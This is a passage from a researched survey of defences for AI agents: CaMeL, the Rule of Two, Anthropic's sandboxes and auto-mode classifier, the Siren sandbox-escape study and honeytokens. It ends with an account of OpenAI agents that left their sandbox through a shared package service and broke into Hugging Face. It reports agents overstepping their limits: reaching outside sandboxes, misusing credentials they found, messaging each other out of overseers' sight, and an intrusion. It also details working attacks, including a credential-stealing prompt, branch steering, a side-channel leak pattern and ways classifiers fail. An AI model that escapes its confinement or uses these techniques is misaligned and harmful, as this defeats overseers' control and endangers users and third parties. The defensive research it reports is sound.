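Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the paper's scenarios, no injection could have succeeded against such an agent.

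## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Most agents choose each step after reading the results of the last one, so an attacker's text can influence every decision. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes most of that influence. One model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads anything else. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a rule before every action.

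Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's title and Bob's email address. An attacker who can edit the notes has added a fake new address for Bob, which the attacker controls, and instructions for the assistant to send the finance folder there too and delete the notes.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

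The simplest protection would be to take away one of the assistant's permissions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let a stranger steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He advises users to avoid combining them. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot relied on all three. Users can also combine them by accident when they connect tools from different makers. Sometimes a single tool provides all three, as with a GitHub connector that could read comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

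Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes damage that leaks nothing, such as deleting files. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant has A and B, so a person must confirm every booking. A research assistant that browses freely has A and C, so it runs in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent with B and C reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another within a session, for example by browsing the web first and losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta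 warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that it fails if a user blindly confirms a warning.

Both rules are containment, since neither requires anyone to recognise malicious text. But sending Bob his document needs all three properties, because the notes are untrusted, the document is private and the email leaves the system. Under the Rule of Two, a person would have to approve every such email. CaMeL tries to require fewer approvals by applying its rules to individual pieces of data instead of whole sessions.

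### Two models, one of which has no tools

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model, the planner, can use tools but sees only the user's request. A quarantined model, the reader, processes untrusted text without access to tools, and its answers go into labelled slots. The planner can, for example, tell the system to email the contents of one slot to the address in another, but it never sees what the slots contain. Ordinary software fills in the values when it carries out the instruction.

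The instruction planted in the notes may control the reader's output, but the reader can't send the finance folder or delete anything. It can still return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the system will then send Bob's document to the attacker. Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had not noticed this flaw until Debenedetti and colleagues described it. His pattern protects the control flow (which actions the agent takes and in what order) but not the data flow (the values those actions use).

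### The program, the tags and the policy check

In CaMeL, the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = get_last_meeting_notes()
title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
file    = fetch_document(title)
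send_email(recipient=address, body="Here it is.", attachment=file)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It also tags every value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The tags are called capabilities, and CaMeL is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". They belong to the same security tradition as Hardy's tokens, but they describe data instead of granting access to a file.

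A value computed from other values inherits their sources, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If everyone at the meeting can read the notes, and the document store lets only the user and Bob open the document, the tags are:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| title | Notes file, reader model | Everyone at the meeting |
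| address | Notes file, reader model | Everyone at the meeting |
| file | Document store, notes file, reader model | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that looks at the call and its tags and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for email might allow a message if the user typed the recipient's address, or if

recipient ∈ Readers(body) ∩ Readers(attachment)

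which means that the recipient may already read everything in the message. Otherwise, the system asks the user.

If nobody has tampered with the notes, Bob's address passes this test and the email goes out without interruption. The planted text changes the recipient to the attacker, who isn't permitted to read the document, so the user gets a warning. The orders to send the finance folder and delete the notes have no effect because the program sends only one email and deletes nothing. Unlike a rule based only on the action "send email", this test can distinguish Bob from the attacker, and it does so without judging whether the notes look suspicious.

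The planted text can still change the title. If it names a different document that Bob may read, such as an outdated contract, the policy allows the wrong file to be sent to him. The policy also interrupts legitimate work. If Bob asked for the document because he didn't have access to it, the tags make the user's reasonable request to send it look like a leak.

The design also improves privacy. The company that hosts the planner never sees the notes or the document, and the reader's job is easy enough that a small model on the user's own computer might do it.

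### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used for most of their prompt injection tests, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks cover office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. Hofer and colleagues note that the planted text sits where an outsider's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defences on GPT-4o. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used its published figures.

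| GPT-4o agent | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL completes fewer of the user's tasks than an undefended agent when there is no attack, but not when there is one, presumably because the undefended agent then often works on the attacker's task instead. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that a reader based on GPT-4 could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails, but that reusing earlier results and extracting routine data with ordinary code could cut token use and delay by up to half.

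Other researchers who ran CaMeL found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and ran all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 29 of the 97 tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran the banking tasks with newer models. CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%) with its policies on and roughly twice as many with them off. The two models tested with policies got the same score, which suggests that better models won't recover all the lost tasks. A more capable planner can write a better program, but the policy will still block a forbidden payment.

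The policies still matter for security. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never require, so fixing the program in advance was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the planned program could have carried out the attack if its data changed. Some attacks got through when Garby and colleagues turned the policies off, but none did with the policies on.

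Stopping every attack in a fixed set is weak evidence on its own that a defence works. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious content from tool results. It also stopped every attack, and the agent still solved 74.1% of its tasks. They took this mainly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were weak. When Ma and colleagues let the attacker adapt, some defences still gave protection, especially those that limit what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise the injection. CaMeL belongs to this broad family.

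### False information

CaMeL's developers reported two successful injections in their original evaluation, and Garby and colleagues examined both. In one, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, which the attacker had changed. The developers considered this outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's words.

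Garby and colleagues built their own agent and ran it under attack 1,296 times. Two attacks succeeded, both in the payment case. Data tracking can establish that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but the user asked the agent to pay the bill in that file. Stopping the payment requires either judging whether the bill is genuine or forbidding the agent to pay any bill that arrives in a file.

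False information is harder to contain when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it must write a branch for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. At best, the agents kept 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

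Foerster and colleagues then disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The reader reported a banner, the program followed its branch for closing banners, and the click took the browser to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering, in which the attacker chooses which of the program's existing branches runs without adding anything to the program.

A policy can't help much here, because an instruction to click at certain coordinates means nothing until someone knows what is displayed there. The researchers tried checking the reader's answer against the page's underlying code and against another model's output. Both checks depend on judging content and can fail as filters do. The researchers built an attack to expose the weaknesses of each.

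### Tasks with an unknown next step

If the user asks the assistant to do whatever is on a to-do list, the planner can't write a program because it can't see the list. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo contain relatively few tasks of this kind. AgentDyn contains many more and, according to *StepGuard* (2026), emphasises plans that change, long workflows and helpful instructions from third parties.

*ActGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved none of the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model that solved 46.7% of them without a defence. CaMeL also solved none with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model solved only 5% without a defence, so the comparison is not very informative. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded in either test, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks. Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor that denies every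 tool call is trivially secure under his definition, so researchers have to measure completed tasks separately.

A planner may also write a program that gets around the restriction. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and had a branch for every available tool. The program was fixed in advance, but it let whoever wrote the file choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policies were off.

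### Side channels

Like Lampson's confined tax program, a CaMeL program might leak a secret without copying it. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that emails an outsider if the user's bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks the obvious version because the decision to send depends on the balance. A longer version gets through:

1. Set two variables, "rich" and "temp", to true.
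2. If the balance is above the threshold, set "temp" to false.
3. If "temp" is still true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, send the email.

The email goes out only when the balance is above the threshold, and in that case the program skips the assignment in step 3. CaMeL updates a variable's tag only on the branch that the program takes, so "rich" is still tagged public. An outsider can't insert these lines directly, because the planner writes the program from the user's request, but a program written for a harmless request might contain the same pattern.

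The software around the interpreter can also leak data. When a policy blocks a program, this software can run another attempt without tracking the information revealed by the failure. Whether a block occurred can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

Even when a user approves a message's exact wording, its timing can leak information. In an example by Dongol, a user approves one reply, and an injected instruction then triggers an attempt to send her private data to the attacker. The monitor allows this only if the data matches the approved reply. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step early if the data matches, so an attacker who can time it can detect the match. This leaks very little, and a practical attack would need a good guess at the secret.

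### Writing policies and approving exceptions

CaMeL's protection depends on its policies, which someone has to write and keep up to date. For Bob's document, the system needs a record of who may read each file and which addresses belong to those people. An organisation may already keep such records, but a private person usually doesn't. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions, and he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about policies.

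When the policy is too strict, the system asks the user to approve the action. The developers acknowledge that users may tire of this and approve everything, in which case the warning about Bob's "new" address won't stop the theft. A later section reports measurements of how often people approve such requests.

### Six simpler patterns

Many agents don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with today's kind of language model. It recommends building agents for narrower purposes and describes six ways to do so, such that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text can't trigger any harmful action.

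| Pattern | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't use anything it looks up |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Planted text can change what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
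| Dual LLM | A planner uses tools, and a reader without tools handles untrusted text | The reader can return a false value |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Planted text can change the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The prompt has already determined what the system looked up |

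The map-reduce pattern suits an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The author of a malicious file can get it sent to the accountants, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

Context minimisation guards against a dishonest user rather than text from a third party. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system turns the request into a database search for current offers. It then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

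Restricted answers are safe only if they are too limited to carry an instruction. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. In his commentary on the paper (2025), Willison wonders whether that is short enough, since a function name could contain a suggestion to run a command that deletes files.

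Dongol has proved that a simple rule works for agents with a fixed plan. Before the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. An injection then can't reveal anything that the plan wouldn't reveal anyway. The computer-checked proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that its timing doesn't depend on a secret. However, an assistant that loses its email tool before it opens the meeting notes can't send Bob anything.

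### Successors to CaMeL

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES, Progent, RTBAS and FORGE in a growing family of systems that enforce fixed policies outside the model. FIDES runs its planner one action at a time and hides tool results from it. The idea has also reached commercial software, with the company Sequrity AI documenting a two-model agent based on CaMeL.

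Some successors try to recover the lost tasks. *SecureClaw* lets the agent keep choosing its actions step by step. In its developers' own comparison, it solved 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, while few attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues' system instead lets the planner write an explicit command that marks an untrusted value as trusted. This allows tasks such as paying the bill in a file, and a reviewer can find each exception in the program. Their agent solved about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on.

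Their system also closes the leak through the "rich" variable, and a proof checker has verified its security theorem. The proof doesn't cover every leak, since secrets can still affect whether a program finishes. The command for trusting a value is also a deliberate gap, and the two successful attacks on their agent used it.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before running any of it. CaMeL might run a long investigation of a security alert before detecting that the last step needs an approval nobody has requested. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds one, it describes the problem to the planner, which can revise the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program. It also can't check rules that depend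 on values the program hasn't fetched yet, and leaves those to CaMeL.

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator treated it as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

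The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, so the receiving planner never sees the summary. On an extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no data policies, so the figures measure only how well each design protects the agents' choice of actions. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

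## Claude Code and Cowork: approval prompts, sandboxes and an action classifier

CaMeL asks the user to approve anything its policies don't allow, and its developers worried that users would tire of being asked. Anthropic has measured how often this happens with its own agents. Its coding agent, Claude Code, at first relied on users to approve its actions. Anthropic then added three protections: a sandbox, a virtual machine for a second agent called Claude Cowork, and a classifier that evaluates actions before they run. In May 2026 it published an account of these protections, including several of their failures.

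### Approval prompts

Claude Code works on a developer's computer, where it edits files, runs commands and uses the network. The first version could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or went online. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who could read a command and understand what it would do.

An approval prompt is part containment and part filter. As in containment, the software blocks the action by default until the user agrees. In practice the user then acts as a filter, much like the gatekeeper in a boxing proposal, and can misjudge the command or not read it at all.

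Anthropic noticed within weeks that users were paying less attention to approval prompts. Users approved about 93% of them, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and even an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of it, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they weren't agreeing to everything. About 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

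The best evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

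The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers with their own files at stake may well do better. But they would have to be several times better at catching dangerous commands before anyone could rely on them.

### The operating-system sandbox

Anthropic's first remedy was to contain the agent by running its commands in a sandbox built from existing Mac and Linux tools. Sandboxed commands can read files and can write within the project folder, but they can't access the network unless someone allows it. The operating system enforces these limits on every command, so Claude Code rarely needs to ask for approval of actions within them, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

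A developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would now see 16. These should mostly concern actions that cross the boundary, which are the ones most worth reading.

Anthropic calls the sandbox "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do. The sandbox is also designed to allow exceptions. A process outside it decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and a persuasive injected instruction or a click by a tired user can cause that process to run a command without them.

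Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run before the limits on it took effect. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's project could run code on the user's machine without permission. Anthropic now delays reading those settings until the user agrees to trust the folder. Saltzer and Schroeder had already insisted in 1975 that access checks must cover start-up as well as normal running.

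### A harmful request from the user

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it. The request looked like ordinary collaboration between colleagues, but the prompt's routine set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code. In 25 total runs of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

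That is a 96% success rate for the attacker, compared with about 0.1% for single attempts on the benchmark from the first section, or 5–6% with 100 adaptive tries. The main difference is where the instruction came from. Developers train models to distrust instructions that arrive in a web page or a file, and classifiers look for actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had typed the instruction, so the actions matched the request. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

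Training the model to refuse more requests might have prevented some of the 24 thefts, but developers have good reasons to handle credentials, and an agent that refused whenever they did so would be of little use. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment are effective here. Egress control can block the transfer whatever the user appears to want, and limits on file access can keep the agent from reading the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, allows the agent to read files, so protection against this attack would come mostly from the sandbox's network rule.

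After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The company then added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork does general office work, and many of its users can't read a command line, so they couldn't judge the commands they were asked to approve. Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise, so for Cowork it chose a boundary that is always on.

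That boundary is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and running programs. It contains only two of the user's real folders, Claude's settings folder and the work folder the user has selected, and the user's passwords stay outside. The product can let the agent only read a folder, read and write to it, or read and write but not delete. If an attacker takes over the agent completely, the damage should be limited to the selected folder, unless the user has connected the agent to other services.

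In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside could grant it an exception. This was stricter than Claude Code's arrangement, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the part that talks to the model outside, which it says had little effect on security. The code the agent runs stayed inside. Anthropic also moved out the small programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, partly because some of them have to reach things that exist only outside the virtual machine. As a result, users and administrators have to judge those programs as they would any other software they install.

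The isolation also blocks companies' own security monitoring. Companies commonly install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on an employee's computer for signs of an intrusion. This software can't inspect anything inside the virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why. The company now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs may also reveal little about a successful injection. If an agent sends data out through a permitted service, Anthropic notes, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

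### Data leaving through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine restricts network traffic with an allowlist. The leak described in the first section went through the address for Anthropic's own servers, which is on that list.

The malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload other files from the user's folder to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as its designers had intended, but the software enforcing the allowlist checked only the destination, not whose account was receiving the files.

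Cowork relies on Anthropic's servers for model responses, but those servers also store files for any customer with an API key, and the allowlist entry permitted both uses. Many ordinary sites also have more than one function. A developer who allows a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries may also let the agent publish files there. Before adding an entry, an administrator therefore has to consider what a stranger with an account could do through the site, as well as whether the company behind it is trustworthy.

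Anthropic fixed this without removing the address. A checkpoint inside the virtual machine now inspects requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the session's temporary token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The checkpoint still applies a fixed rule that compares tokens and does not evaluate the files' contents or the agent's reason for sending them.

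The standard parts of these systems, which other companies had spent years attacking and repairing, held up in all of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's own allowlist software failed here, and the company now advises others to be wary of custom components. The advice is sound but hard to follow completely, since somebody has to write the rules that connect standard parts to a new product.

### Auto mode

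A sandbox can't help much with a task that must happen outside it, such as changing a company's live systems. For this kind of work, Anthropic built auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. The company released it as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team accounts in August.

Auto mode acts at two points. When Claude reads a web page, a file or the output of a tool, a probe checks the material for attempts to hijack the agent and adds a warning if it finds one. Before an action runs, a classifier decides whether to allow it, looking for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually.

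The classifier doesn't see Claude's reasoning. Backslash Security, which sells security software, explains that an agent could otherwise use its reasoning to persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. The classifier therefore compares what the user asked for with what is about to run. This removes the channel Yudkowsky used to persuade his gatekeepers, although a misleading command could still deceive the classifier.

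Auto mode filters actions, and it caught about 83% of the real cases of overreach mentioned in the first section. It did better on the dangerous commands from the experiment with human testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have made almost no difference in that test, raising the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%, and letting 110 dangerous commands through.

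Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Developers might prefer manual approval when they work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious.

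Some of the actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic show an advantage it has over a sandbox. When somebody asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude was about to assign a role with full control of the account. An access rule could only have allowed or forbidden role assignments in general, but the classifier blocked this one because the role didn't match the request. In another case, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

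Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, then attacked the classifier by inserting synthetic misbehaviour into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks that Apollo had held back, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

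### Rehberger's test of auto mode

Anthropic's case for auto mode included a prompt injection test, for which it hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or either of two other Claude models. But even with auto mode off and no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show very little about what auto mode added. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

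Rehberger, whose demonstration against a computer-operating Claude is described in the first section, tested whether the zero result would hold against an attack designed to break it. In his blog post *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he asked Claude Code to summarise a web page he had prepared. The page led the agent through steps that each looked reasonable until it ran his code on the user's machine. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that another version worked in three of five in one configuration and four of five in another.

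These rates are very uncertain, as Rehberger says, because each comes from only five runs. Three successes in five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, though even 15% is well above zero. The two results don't contradict each other, because Rehberger's attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues had found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in the twelve defences they tested.

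The attack also suggests why such cases are hard for an action classifier. Rehberger's page made the harmful route look like the sensible way to finish the user's task, without ordering the agent to do anything harmful, so each action would pass a check against the user's request.

In a few runs auto mode made things worse. Claude detected that the machine had been compromised and tried to stop the malicious program, but the classifier, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command to stop it. A false positive usually only delays the user a little, but here it protected the attacker. Willison observes that the safety mechanism had become part of the failure. The classifier probably blocked the command because stopping a running program looks destructive, and it is designed to check actions that look destructive.

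*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the behaviour was as designed. According to Crosley, the company regards auto mode as a best effort, and operating-system isolation together with egress control as the real boundary. This position agrees with Anthropic's May account and with Rehberger's own conclusion. Rehberger and Willison advise running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. Anthropic's position is harder to reconcile with making auto mode the default for people who may never set up such a boundary.

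### Siren

If the sandbox is the real boundary, it matters whether an agent stays inside when the sandbox has a flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of the company's own evaluations found that models had used flaws in several misconfigured sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system. The next section describes agents that went further.

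*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a benchmark that tests whether an agent is able to escape its sandbox. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested whether Claude models would leave when they could. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened. Something that would help finish the task, such as a file or a password, is placed outside the sandbox, and nobody tells the model that it may leave.

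*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, some of which add pressure such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Six models were tested without the safeguards they normally have in products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the weakened sandboxes ran inside a stronger one, so an agent that got out couldn't affect any real system.

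The researchers measured how often a model reached outside, including failed attempts, and how often there was misaligned use, meaning the model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The four newest models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6–1.6%, so at most about 8% of the cases in which they reached outside ended in misuse. Misaligned use was much more common in two older models, occurring in 25.8% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

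Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models behave better. 杨 reports that the researchers think training on examples and practice tasks that involve boundaries may have contributed, but other causes remain unclear. Without knowing the cause, the company can't assume the next model will keep the improvement. That is a good reason to run Siren on each new model before release, as it now does.

The pressure in the scenarios mattered less than the instructions. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. For five of the six models, removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points. Similarly, AutoDojo found that injections succeeded more often when the user had left the task open. Broad instructions make an agent more convenient to use, but they also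 let it decide the limits of its task.

The researchers then tried three mitigations that a company could apply without retraining the model.

| Mitigation | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe the sandbox and list six rules, such as stopping to say when the task needs something the model wasn't given | Models reached outside 68–96% less often |
| Give the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Rate of reaching outside fell by 7–33 percentage points |
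| Auto mode | Blocked 96–100% of cases of misaligned use in offline replays |
| All three together | Models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios, with no misaligned use by five of the six models and 0.1% by Mythos 5 |

The auto mode figure comes from Cross (2026), *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*. It is based on replays of recorded cases, in which the agent couldn't try something else after being blocked, so it may overstate how well the classifier would work in live use.

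Auto mode is the only filter of the three, and none of them is containment. The rules and the reporting tool change what the model tends to do, as training does. Their strong results suggest that much of the reaching outside came from uncertainty about what the model was allowed to do, and that a few plain sentences resolved it. The reporting tool also gave the model a way to respond to a weakness other than exploiting it or abandoning the task.

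Faisal concludes that clear rules do more than any barrier, but the test can't support that. The researchers put a flaw in every barrier in Siren, so the results can't show how rules compare with a sound sandbox. Siren also has no attacker, so it doesn't test rules against prompt injection. A written rule protects only while the model follows it, and a prompt injection gets the model to follow something else. Anthropic says that the mitigations don't replace configuring sandboxes correctly and fixing their flaws, and that the rates apply to the test's tempting scenarios, not to ordinary use.

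Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens*, published on 3 December 2026, nine days after the Siren results, proposes a way to catch agents that leave anyway. Developers plant honeytokens, items such as fake passwords that no legitimate task requires. An agent that uses one has almost certainly gone beyond its task, and software attached to the running model can stop it. This is a practical version of the tripwire in the boxing literature, and it is close to what Anthropic's staff did when they marked the Slack thread. The software doesn't have to judge what the agent meant, because it only has to recognise a planted string. But an agent that goes straight to a real password, or that recognises the fake one and avoids it, won't trigger the check.

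## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

Siren's sandboxes had deliberate flaws, and there was a stronger sandbox behind each one. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found real flaws in a working sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its team of three included a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

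### One opening in the sandbox

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The classifiers around OpenAI's public models are meant to block this kind of work, so a model tested behind them would look less able than it is. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that it had therefore run the test without them.

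About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its classifiers off.

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which downloaded packages from the internet and stored them. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but the agents shared this service, many with the same login. The permitted route out of the sandbox therefore led to a machine that had its own internet connection and that other agents could also reach.

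### From a note to an intrusion

The trouble started in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began leaving their own, and Artifactory became a message board. The login OpenAI had given the agents allowed this, so they didn't have to exploit any flaw.

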